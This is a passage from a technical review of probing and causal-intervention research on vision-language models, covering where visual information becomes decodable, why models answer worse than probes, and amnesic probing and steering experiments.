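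The control doesn't rule out a simpler explanation for two of the tasks. In the counting and yes-or-no tasks, the relevant object is the one that matches a word in the prompt, such as "red". The probe might detect that match rather than the object's relevance to the task, and none of the control prompts singled out one object in this way. The spatial task avoids this problem because its question names only the green square, and the probe has to distinguish between the two other objects. It is therefore the best evidence that the image tokens represent which object the question is about. Song and colleagues also found that adding or subtracting this signal changes the models' answers.

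The prompt also changed how strongly the image tokens represented color and shape. To measure this, the researchers computed a direction for each color and shape from pictures without any text. The direction for "red", for example, was the average vector of all red objects minus the average of all objects. Compared with a plain description of the objects, the prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" moved an object's vectors toward the direction for its own shape and hardly affected color. A prompt about color had the opposite effect.

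Liu and colleagues also put text before the image, and the gains were mostly small. Adding the name of the object raised the score for matching points from 46.1 to 46.5. The largest gain was for outlining objects in photographs of highways at night, where a sentence giving the time of day and type of road raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2. An unrelated sentence lowered it to 63.2, and one that wrongly described a city street in daytime lowered it to 62.1. The content of the text matters here too, but a helpful prompt doesn't always make the image tokens much more useful.

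### Probes at every token position

Most studies average over many tokens, which hides how information is spread among them. In *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each token position at each layer of Molmo, a model that places the image before the text. They used 8,220 generated pictures, each showing 1 to 200 simple shapes on a white background, and 1,000 COCO photographs. The probes had two hidden layers, although the method section is titled "Linear Probing".

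Classifiers could decode the number of shapes with high accuracy from almost every position at every layer. Other properties, such as the main color, were somewhat harder to decode. At the word positions, classifiers decoded all three tested properties well from the first layer onward, so visual information must reach the words almost immediately. The same was true of most properties in photographs, but the main type of object became easier to decode from the words only gradually.

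These results seem to conflict with *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), which classes about 40% of image tokens at the language model's input as "sink" or "dead" tokens. Sink tokens have nearly the same vector whatever the picture shows, so a probe trained on one of them should learn little about the picture. But attention inside the language model can spread information to these positions, and a flexible probe may use very small differences between vectors. The results may also differ because the two papers studied different models.

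Hannan and colleagues then removed image tokens at random and asked Molmo how many shapes there were. Removing half the tokens halved its accuracy, and removing 75% brought it close to zero. This is surprising if the number can be read from almost every token. Hannan and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to get the number from only some tokens. Alternatively, the probes may have relied on how crowded the picture was. A picture with 200 shapes looks very different from one with 5, and a token could reflect this difference without representing each shape. Probing an untrained model or adding a control task would help test this.

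### When the identity of an object becomes decodable

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, used probes to study why vision-language models often answer factual questions less accurately about an object in a picture than about the same object named in text. They compared three LLaVA-style models, which join an existing encoder and language model, with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemma's developers trained it on images and text together from the start. Qwen2.5-VL has the same general design as the LLaVA models, but its developers trained it on far more image-text data.

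The researchers showed each model 2,500 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, pairing every photograph with a factual question about the object in it. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of the question's words and trained a linear probe to predict the object's class from that average. In the LLaVA-style models, the probe's accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, it was high at every layer.

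These probes show when the object's identity reaches the words of the question. It may be decodable from the image tokens much earlier, in the early layers of the LLaVA-style models. Chandhok and colleagues' probe on the encoder of LLaVA-NEXT, a closely related model, recognized the main object in most photographs.

The questions could also have given away some of the answers. GPT-4.1 was given the class name before writing them, and a question about wingspan suggests a bird. Probes scored poorly on the early layers of the LLaVA-style models, which suggests that this leak was small, unless those layers made the words' meaning hard for the probe to use. A probe trained on the question without the image would measure the leak.

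### How late recognition could harm factual recall

Suppose a vision-language model receives a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and has to say which country it is in. Venhoff and colleagues describe this as a two-step problem, in which the model must first identify the glacier and then recall where it is. In a text-only language model, feedforward steps in the early layers retrieve facts about an entity at the positions of its name, and later layers carry the relevant fact to the last position. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so if a vision-language model identifies the glacier only in its middle layers, it cannot use the early layers to retrieve "Argentina".

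Under this account, models that identify objects late should have more trouble recalling facts from pictures. The researchers tested 14 models, counting only questions where the model could name the entity in the picture. Eleven did worse when given the picture than when given the name in text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five models they probed, first when the models answered directly and then when they reasoned in writing before answering. For the LLaVA-style models and Qwen2.5-VL, the scores with the name come from the language model each was built from.

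| Model | Identity decodable from question words | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Name, reasoning | Picture, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Late | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Late | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE | Late | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Early | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Early | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |

The direct answers fit the prediction well. The three models with late recognition lost 11 to 18 points when given a picture instead of a name, while the other two lost at most 2. But five models is a small sample, and the two groups also differ in how much image data their developers used.

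Venhoff and colleagues then tested the cause and found that the text-only language models relied on early layers at the entity's name and on middle-to-late layers at the last position. The LLaVA-style models relied only on the middle-to-late layers at the last position, while Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL relied on both, whether the entity was given as text or as a picture. When they copied early-layer feedforward outputs from the text-only models into the LLaVA-style ones, they recovered 35% of the answers that only the text-only models had got right, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions.

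The copied outputs came from a model that had read the entity's name, so this shows that the LLaVA-style models lack useful early-layer outputs, but it doesn't show that late recognition is the reason. Another of their comparisons tested the timing more directly by copying a LLaVA-style model's own image-token vectors from later layers into earlier ones, which should help if the right representation arrives too late. This recovered only 13% of the answers, no better than the random copying. But in two of the three models, the copied vectors came from layers 6 to 16, which may have been too early to contain a complete representation of the entity.

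In a third test, the models reasoned in writing. They first described the picture, which should turn the entity into words that the early layers can use. Most of the 14 models gained more from reasoning with pictures than with names, which Venhoff and colleagues see as support for their account. The five probed models fit the account less well. The gap between picture and name narrowed in only one of the three LLaVA-style models. Qwen2.5-VL gained 15 points with pictures although it had almost no gap to close, so reasoning must also help with pictures for other reasons.

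Late recognition is still a plausible part of the explanation. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that the projector's output resembles the representations in a language model's middle layers more than those at its input, so the early layers may receive vectors in a form they can't use. Venhoff and colleagues similarly found that the outputs of LLaVA-style projectors are almost at right angles to word vectors. They did not report the same measurement for Gemma or Qwen2.5-VL, so it is unclear whether the two groups of models differ in this respect.

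### The last position

*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) compared probes at different positions on questions about documents. For most models and tasks, probes on the averaged image tokens scored close to the 50% expected by chance. Probes on the words did much better, and probes on the last position usually did best. In many cases, accuracy at the last position was low in the early layers and rose substantially in the later ones.

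The paper points out that averaging may partly explain the low scores for image tokens. The probes also had to predict the answer, and where the question varied between documents, image tokens that came before the question couldn't have contained the information the probes needed.

In the driving study, the rise often took only a few layers. When probes identified which of a truck's blinkers was on, their accuracy at short distances rose from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model, on the scale where chance is 0%. For counting pedestrians at 10 meters, Ovis2.5's score rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16.

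These probes combined the averaged image tokens with the last position, so they can't show directly which of the two improved. For the blinkers, it was probably the last position, because the average over the image had revealed almost nothing about them in the encoder. If the image came before the question, its tokens also could not have drawn on the question. The last position can collect details from individual image tokens before averaging dilutes them, which may explain why the language model also made distant objects easier to detect. For pedestrians at 50 meters, Ovis2.5's score rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model.

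Orientation was an exception. At short distances, probes on the left and right halves of the image could decode which way a bicycle was facing from the encoder of some models, including Ovis2.5. Yet probes on the plain average and on the last position did poorly throughout the language model. The encoder had kept enough spatial detail to determine the orientation, but the language model apparently did not carry this information to the last position in a linearly decodable form.

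*How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) tests what the last position represents at each layer by changing the question. The researchers trained a linear probe on dog breeds with one fixed question, then tested it on new images with a reworded or negated version. If the probe still works after the rewording, that layer's representation of the breed doesn't depend on the exact wording. If it fails only when the question's meaning changes, the layer probably combines the breed with that meaning.

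### Which layer patterns hold across architectures

The most consistent pattern is that information needed for the answer becomes decodable at the last position in the middle or later layers. This pattern appeared in all six driving models and in many of the models tested on documents. The driving models use three families of image encoder, but all six are built on Qwen language models, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the pattern holds across encoders than that it holds across language models. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* finds that models divide the stages of processing differently across their layers, so a layer number or depth found in one model may not apply to another.

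The point at which visual information reaches the words of the question varies much more. It was late in the LLaVA-style models but early in Gemma, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo. General design can't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-VL has the same general design as the LLaVA models. Venhoff and colleagues think the amount of training on images matters most, and note that this training included over 4 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-VL. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of training, and doing so would require probing the same model at several points in its training. Molmo's early result is also hard to compare with the others, because Hannan and colleagues used more flexible probes and simpler properties.

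Results for image tokens depend on the test as well as the model. Liu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT, while the trained probes on Molmo's image tokens gave similar accuracy at all layers. Song and colleagues found that the prompt affected image tokens in both models they tested, but causal attention makes this impossible when the image comes before the prompt.

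Some designs have no single path from encoder to answer. Llama 3.2 keeps its image vectors fixed and has the text tokens attend to them at regular intervals, so the image tokens have no changes to track from layer to layer. Qwen3-VL, one of the driving models, sends features from four encoder layers into different layers of the language model. A property that becomes easier to decode partway through its language model may therefore have just arrived from the encoder rather than been computed by the language model.

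## When a probe finds the answer and the model gets it wrong

A probe on a model's image encoder can often identify a property that the model itself gets wrong when asked about it. Many researchers conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to use it. To locate the failure, they compare the accuracy of probes on the encoder, on the projector and inside the language model with the accuracy of the model's own answers on the same images. If accuracy drops sharply between two of these points, the cause may lie between them.

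This reasoning holds only if the scores measure the same ability. But probes are usually trained on labelled examples that the model doesn't get, and some probes are tested on an easier question.

### Probe and answer accuracy at each stage

Chandhok and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoder's averaged output, the projector's averaged output, and the averaged vectors of the language model's output tokens. They also asked each model in words, listing the possible answers in the question. The common objects, dogs and birds came from 15 categories each, so chance was about 7%. Chance was 25% for counting (one to four objects) and relative position (left, right, above or below).

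The table shows accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and, in the last column, for CLIP, which supplies LLaVA-1.5's image encoder. CLIP was given no labelled examples, and its answer was the option whose text vector was closest to the image vector.

| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output-token probe | LLaVA-1.5's answers | CLIP's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 95.6 |
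| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 84.0 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 71.0 |
| Number of objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 49.0 |
| Relative position | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 31.0 |

The gap depends heavily on the task. LLaVA-1.5's answers were 7 points behind the encoder probe on common objects and 72 points behind on dog breeds, but they beat the probe on relative position. The projector lost at most 5 points on any task.

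Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to chance on most tasks, but, as noted earlier, this control can't reveal memorization.

### The advantage of labelled examples

The dog probe was trained on 1,500 labelled photographs, about 100 of each breed, and only had to learn which vectors went with which of 15 labels. LLaVA-1.5 had to connect the same vectors with names such as "bluetick" using whatever it had learned in training, and only 0.17% of its instruction-tuning data concerned dog breeds. A model could therefore fail this test without ignoring the visual information, because it never learned which name belongs to which appearance.

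CLIP chose from a list of options but had no labelled examples, so its scores help show how much those examples matter. On dog breeds it scored 84.0%, only 10 points below a probe trained on its encoder. The probe's labelled examples are therefore unlikely to explain most of LLaVA-1.5's 72-point gap.

On counting, a probe trained on CLIP's encoder with labelled examples scored 93.5%, LLaVA-1.5 scored 81.0%, and CLIP without labelled examples scored 49.0%. Chandhok and colleagues blame the language model for the drop from the probe's score to LLaVA-1.5's, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the labelled examples could easily account for the 12.5-point gap.

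CLIP had an advantage in identifying breeds because it was trained to match pictures with captions that named them. LLaVA-1.5 keeps CLIP's image encoder but not the text encoder that learned those matches, so its language model had to learn them again from far fewer examples. Chandhok and colleagues also suspect that the joint training of projector and language model included too few examples of fine-grained categories. They cite earlier evidence that text-only language models contain a good deal of information about such categories, so the problem is more likely a missing connection between images and this information than a lack of it.

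Probing the output tokens addresses the objection more directly, because this probe gets the same labelled examples as the encoder probe. It reached only 25.9% on dog breeds, so labelled training alone doesn't close the gap. But the output tokens contain the model's answer, so a probe on them will tend to reproduce the model's mistakes. Chandhok and colleagues did not probe the image tokens inside the language model, where the breed might still have been decodable.

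For InstructBLIP, another generative model, the output-token probe identified 60.7% of birds, while the model named only 13.0% correctly in its written answers. On common objects, the figures were 95.0% and 70.0%. The output vectors often contained the right answer, but the model failed to put it into words. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction tuning.

A larger language model also helped. LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion. The encoder probes stayed at 90% to 91%, so a gap of more than 40 points remained.

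### Comparisons without a trained probe

A fairer comparison would test the encoder without any labelled training. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues did this on five of the six tasks in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025). They paired each of four image encoders with the same language model, Vicuna, in models where only the projector had learned from image-text data, so each encoder was identical inside and outside the full model.

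In three of the tasks, the first picture has one marked point and the second has four, and the goal is to find which of the four matches. Depending on the task, the match is the same physical point under different lighting, the same part of a different animal, or a part with the same function. To test an encoder alone, Fu and colleagues chose the point whose vector was most similar to that of the point in the first picture. They also compared vectors to match art styles and to find the one picture showing a different object. Only the depth task, judging which of two objects is nearer, used a trained head.

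The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the encoders and for the full models that contain them.

| Task | Chance | DINOv2 alone | Model with DINOv2 | CLIP alone | Model with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer object | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Same physical point | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Same part | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
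| Same art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Different object | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

The models did little better with real images than with blank ones. The model built on DINOv2, for instance, scored 59.7% on depth and 25.1% on matching physical points when given a blank image. Although DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, the model built on it led on none.

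These results are hard to attribute to labelled examples, because the encoders were given none for most of the tasks. But the researchers did help the encoders in other ways, by choosing a suitable calculation for each task and supplying the coordinates of the marked points. The models, in contrast, had to understand the instructions, find small circles and letters in pictures only 224 pixels high, and compare two pictures joined into one.

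Some scores were also well below chance, which a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain. A model can do worse than guessing if it strongly prefers certain letters or gives answers that the scoring can't recognize.

Fu and colleagues report that the language model in these systems stayed frozen while the projector was trained, so it never adapted to visual input. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence about models whose developers trained all the parts together. However, they found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained further as part of the full model.

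### Training the model on the task

Fu and colleagues then tested each part of the model to find the fault. Comparing vectors still worked on the image tokens after the projector and through most of the language model, although accuracy fell in the final layer on some tasks. The visual information was therefore still available to the language model.

To check whether the models had misunderstood the questions, the researchers added one, five or ten trainable vectors to the start of the prompt. They trained these on 1,000 labelled examples and kept everything else frozen. Accuracy rose only slightly, and using more vectors helped little. This makes poor wording an unlikely explanation for the wrong answers, but a few added vectors may be too few to teach a language model a new visual skill.

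They next tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. Each version had 16.7 million trainable parameters and learned from 5,000 labelled examples. On most tasks, tuning the language model raised accuracy the most, though the gains were smaller on finding the different object. In the point-matching tasks, it also increased attention to the marked points.

Tuning the language model also reduced the preference for certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this preference by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for each letter to appear as often as it should. On the function-matching task, the distance was 0.52 before tuning, 0.59 after they tuned the encoder, 0.39 after the projector and 0.19 after the language model.

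Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. Their tuning experiment supports this, but it also partly supports the objection about unequal training. The language model made better use of the same visual vectors after it was tuned on labelled examples, so at least part of the original gap came from a lack of training on the task.

Tuning one part of a model may improve its answers the most even if another part caused the errors. If the projector's output doesn't suit the language model, changing either one could in principle fix the mismatch, and tuning the language model may help more simply because it is easier to adapt.

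Putting an example in the prompt is an easier way to give the model some of the probe's advantage. On the task of finding the different object, a single worked example raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 43.0% to 45.2%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Most probes are also trained on far more than one example.

Examples can help more when a method uses the model's internal features directly. Mitra (2025), in *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, notes that large generative models classify less well than smaller models such as CLIP. When the generative models' internal features were used instead, classification improved with more examples. Labelled examples can therefore make internal information useful for classification, but this result doesn't show that the model's ordinary answers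 would improve in the same way.

### Coordinates in scatter plots

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues made 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 colored shapes. They asked three models to count the shapes, give their coordinates, find the distance between two of them, identify the highest or lowest value, and calculate the average position. InternVL3 answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and Llama 3.2 55%. All three models counted correctly every time when there was one shape and failed every time when there were 16.

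A probe predicted the coordinates of a named shape, such as the red square, with 100% accuracy from every model's encoder. The test plots used coordinate combinations that were absent from the training plots, so the probe couldn't have memorized them. Inside the language model, accuracy stayed fairly high for InternVL3, rose gradually for Llama 3.2 without reaching the encoder's level, and dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore place the fault in the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model.

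That conclusion relies on two probes with very different inputs. In the encoder, the probe received the vectors of all the patches joined end to end. For Llama 3.2, this meant 1,601 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, or just over 2 million inputs. In the language model, the probe received only the vectors of the words in the prompt. A lower score there shows that the coordinates were harder to decode from the words, but the image tokens might still have contained them.

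The document probes in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* also scored very differently at different positions. A researcher who compared only one of those scores with the model's answers could misjudge where information was missing.

The encoder probe also had an easier task than the model. All the plots in the original benchmark had axes from 0 to 8, so a given position in the image always corresponded to the same coordinates. A probe trained on such plots can learn this mapping without reading the axis labels, whereas a model that answers in words has to work out the scale.

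Other tests support the claim that obtaining the coordinates was difficult. Llama 3.2's accuracy at listing all the points fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the more crowded ones. Giving Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates substantially improved their performance on most of the basic tasks. The performance of InternVL3, which could already list coordinates accurately, changed little.

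Distance was an exception for Llama 3.2, because supplying the correct coordinates did not improve the model's answers. A probe on its encoder predicted distances perfectly and probes on its language model did poorly, which had again suggested that information was lost between the two. Most of the model's errors were of only one unit, and Tartaglini and colleagues suspect that the squaring and square roots in the distance formula caused them. The encoder probe could learn to classify distances directly, so its perfect score does not show whether the model could do this arithmetic.

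Tartaglini and colleagues also tested whether more training would solve the problem. They tuned all the parameters of each model on up to 100,000 examples covering the five basic tasks and four tasks about overall patterns, such as correlations and clusters.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 54.2% | 77.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 59.4% | 77.9% |
| InternVL3 | 67.1% | 85.9% |

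By comparison, the position probes needed only 1,200 training plots. This is evidence that a lack of labelled examples isn't the whole explanation. However, the averages in the table cover several tasks that are harder than finding a point.

Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture limits them. But all three models could fit the answers, reaching 98% to 99% on their training examples, and did worse on new plots. More varied examples or a different training method might reduce that gap without a new architecture.

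### Arrows and paths in diagrams

The evidence that models overlook available information is weaker for diagrams of nodes joined by arrows. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* tested Qwen3-VL 8B on five-node diagrams. The model named a node's color correctly 95.5% of the time and an arrow's color 80.6% of the time. It scored only 53.9% on an arrow's direction and 55.9% on whether a two-step path joined two nodes, where chance was 50%.

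The paper concludes that direction and paths are decodable even though the model can't answer questions about them. It counts a property as decodable if a probe beats chance at any position. In the image encoder, probes for the properties of arrows stayed close to chance, even at the best position in each layer. For paths, probes on the words of the question were only slightly above chance.

Picking the best position makes it easier to score above 50% by luck. Each test set had 100 diagrams per answer, so a two-way test used 200. If 100 independent probes guessed on such a test, the best would typically score about 59%. Neighboring patches aren't independent, and these probes could also answer that the arrow was absent, which lowers the score from guessing. Still, a best score just above 50% is weak evidence of a signal. The model's own accuracy was also slightly above 50%, so it may have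 been using about as much information as the probes could find.

The probes might have missed information spread over several patches, since each read one vector at a time. An arrow's direction depends on the arrowhead and on the identity of the nodes at both ends. A probe that combines patches could test whether the encoder represents this relation across several vectors rather than in any single one.

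In the same study, some of the probes first trained to predict the color of node A reached 100% accuracy at certain patches by predicting the color of whatever node was there, without recognizing node A. The researchers prevented this shortcut by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the correct answer was "absent." Otherwise, they would have wrongly credited the encoder with identifying node A.

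The pattern was similar on flowcharts, where Qwen3-VL scored exactly 50% on both arrow direction and paths, while probes at the best positions exceeded chance. Exceeding chance is a low threshold, so the size of the gap again matters.

### Blurred images and unchanged answers

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* compares a probe's accuracy with how often the model changes its answer. The study blurs the part of an image most relevant to a question and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It then trains a probe on the model's encoder to distinguish blurred images from originals.

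The main comparison used 83 images on which blurring had hardly affected Qwen3-VL's predictions. Across six models, the probes distinguished blurred images from originals 72% to 79% of the time, while the most likely next token changed on 2% to 11% of the images. The study's gap, the first figure minus the second, was 66 to 71 percentage points.

Much of that gap comes from comparing different scales. A probe scores 50% by chance, so even an encoder that captures nothing about blur would produce a gap of 0.50 if the model never changed its answer. Rescaling the probe scores so that chance is zero and perfect accuracy is one shrinks the gaps to between 0.38 and 0.47, but these figures still compare two different abilities.

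A probe can detect blur from missing texture or softened edges without information about what the image shows. Suppose a model is asked whether a picture contains a spoon. If the spoon is blurred but still recognizable, the encoder should represent the blur and the model should still answer yes.

Most of the answers that blurring affected least seem to have been correct. In the least affected fifth, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% on POPE, a test of whether objects are present, and 15.0% on MMVP, a test of basic visual differences. The most affected fifth on MMVP had a higher error rate, 25.0%.

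The choice of images also guaranteed a low rate of change for Qwen3-VL. The results for the other five models are more informative because the researchers did not use those models to select the images. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-VL's predictions stayed nearly unchanged on about 42% of samples when the researchers blurred only the relevant region, but on only 6% when they blurred the whole image, so the model was responding to visual input in general.

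A better test would be to train a probe to answer the original question, then compare its answers with the model's on clean and blurred images. The best examples to test are the 11 that Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 all answered wrongly with high confidence while responding little to blurring. If a probe could identify the object or property in those images, the claim that the models overlooked available evidence would be much stronger.

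### When the encoder may be at fault

Chandhok and colleagues identify relative position as the task on which the encoder itself was weak. Their probes on the encoders of seven models all scored close to 50% on this task, well below the scores for objects and counts. But averaging the patch vectors removes much of the information about location, and the probe did not receive the question.

The missing question could explain the score almost exactly. Saying where a dog is relative to a cat requires knowing which animal is the reference. Without the question, a probe might detect only whether the two objects are side by side or one above the other. It would then have to guess between two of the four answers, so it would score 50%.

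LLaVA-1.5's own answers are also evidence against a weak encoder. The 13-billion-parameter version answered 74.0% of the position questions correctly, although the probe on its encoder scored 50.5%. A text-only language model scored 25.6% on the same questions, so LLaVA-1.5 can't have relied on guessing from how objects are usually arranged. Its information about position came through the encoder, which must have contained more than the probe found.

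Some encoders had little usable information for other tasks. In Fu and colleagues' test of matching parts with the same function, SigLIP's vectors gave 24.8% accuracy, no better than chance, and CLIP's gave 29.5%. Since the test used only vector similarity, a trained probe might do better. Still, these results give no reason to attribute errors on that task to the language model.

The encoder may also contain the right information in a layer that the language model never receives. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) compared models that used different encoder layers and found that shallow and middle layers worked better for counting and locating objects, while deep layers worked better for reading text. If a model receives only a deep layer, its counting errors may come from the choice of layer rather than from the language model.

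Language models can also make up for weak visual features. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted self-attention in three models with CLIP encoders, which left the image vectors with less information about their surroundings. The language model could largely compensate for this loss, so it isn't always the weakest part of the system.

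In some cases the error may occur even later. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* cites 2026 work by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared CLIP and MAE) on detecting whether objects are present in photographs. Probes on the models' hidden states did much better than the models' own answers, and the team traced most of the gap to the output head, the final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities. Like the bird results for InstructBLIP, this suggests that a model can lose an answer after most of the visual processing.

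Researchers have also found evidence of unused information without training a probe. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) used attention in the deeper layers to find the relevant parts of an image and then highlighted them for the model. Accuracy rose in several model families without further training, so the models already had information that could improve their answers.

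## Tests of whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished and without using the model's output, so a high score shows only that the activations correlate with the property. The model's later layers may not use that information, as with the sentence models that encoded tense without needing it.

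Interventions test more directly whether a model uses what a probe finds. A researcher changes the activations, lets the rest of the model run, and checks whether the output changes. Belinkov describes two such studies of language models. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a model's activations, and the model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. They concluded that probes can find information the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties that probes had found and concluded that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses a property. Both conclusions can be true, since a model may use some decodable properties and not others.

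### Removing a property

Amnesic probing starts with a linear probe for the property. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher removes it from each activation vector h:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

The edited vectors all have a value of zero along w, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher trains another probe on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than the majority baseline.

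Elazar and colleagues removed directions from BERT's final vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Removing any direction can make predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
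|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The results for parts of speech are good evidence that the model uses this information, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical role is weaker evidence, because the edit removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, leaving only 30. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct role back to the model and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the edit must have removed other information too.

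Phrase boundaries were easy to decode from BERT, but removing them did not hurt its word predictions. This null result applies only to one task and one point in the model. BERT could see the word it was predicting, which explains its 94% accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Earlier layers might also have already used the boundaries, and a nonlinear form of the information could have remained after the removal.

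A drop in performance can mislead too, because the edit may remove properties that merely accompany the target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit on completeness, C, which is how fully it changes the target property, and on selectivity, S, which here means how well it leaves other properties alone. Its reliability is their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is zero. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that nonlinear edits may be more complete but may also cause more unintended changes to other properties, which makes a change in the model's behavior harder to interpret.

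### Adding a direction to image tokens

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. The researcher averages the activations for images that show a concept, subtracts the average for images that don't, and adds the difference to the activations for a new image:

v = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If the model then describes the concept, its later layers respond to v, but they may not use v when processing ordinary images. If its output doesn't change, the model may not use v, or the edit may have been too weak, too late or at the wrong positions.

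In *Line of Sight*, linear probes on LLaVA-NEXT's averaged image tokens recognized the 1,000 ImageNet classes about as well as classifiers trained on the features of self-supervised image encoders. To steer the model, the researchers then picked random pairs of classes and, for each pair, added the difference between the two class averages to every image token at one layer.

The edits changed the subject of the model's descriptions but kept some of the original scene. Given a photograph of a chicken and an edit toward "pizza", the model described a roasted chicken at medium strength and a pizza at high strength. With an edit toward "backpack", its description of two lions changed to two people in lion costumes, and then to two people wearing backpacks.

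A language model scored the answers for coherence and for how far they had moved toward the target class, and its scores correlated strongly with human judgments. The paper reports the trade-off between these two scores at each layer instead of a success rate. Steering worked best in the early to middle layers and became less effective with depth. Vectors derived from images worked much better than random ones, but vectors derived from class names did not, so the effect was specific to the image-derived directions. Chen and colleagues made no such comparison when they edited depth in a diffusion model. However, the image-derived directions came from class averages, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the directions the probes learned.

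The researchers also replaced all image tokens with zeros at one layer at a time. Doing this after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, and they conclude that the image information had already moved to the text tokens. Coherence is a poor measure of this, because a fluent description of the wrong object would score well. The weaker effect of steering in later layers is better evidence for their conclusion.

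### Which visual concepts can be steered

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of concept in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families. They computed a vector for each concept from the activations at the last position for 100 pairs of images. For entities such as a cat or an apple, they paired an image of the object with a copy that had the object edited out. For visual styles, they paired a picture with a stylized copy. For emotions, they paired pictures of contentment with pictures of each other emotion. For abstract concepts, they paired pictures of the concept with pictures of its opposite, such as peace with war.

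The table shows how often steering succeeded at each model's best layer. Evenness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of success across layers. It is near 0 if only a few layers work and 1 if all work equally well. For the Gemma 3 models, the last column shows the layers where steering brought the output closest in meaning to the concept.

| Concept | Average success | Range across models | Evenness | Best layers in Gemma 3 |
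|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 75.4% | 55.6–90.0% | 0.341 | Middle |
| Entity | 58.7% | 39.5–64.7% | 0.071 | Middle and final |
| Style | 25.7% | 11.8–56.2% | 0.338 | Widely spread |
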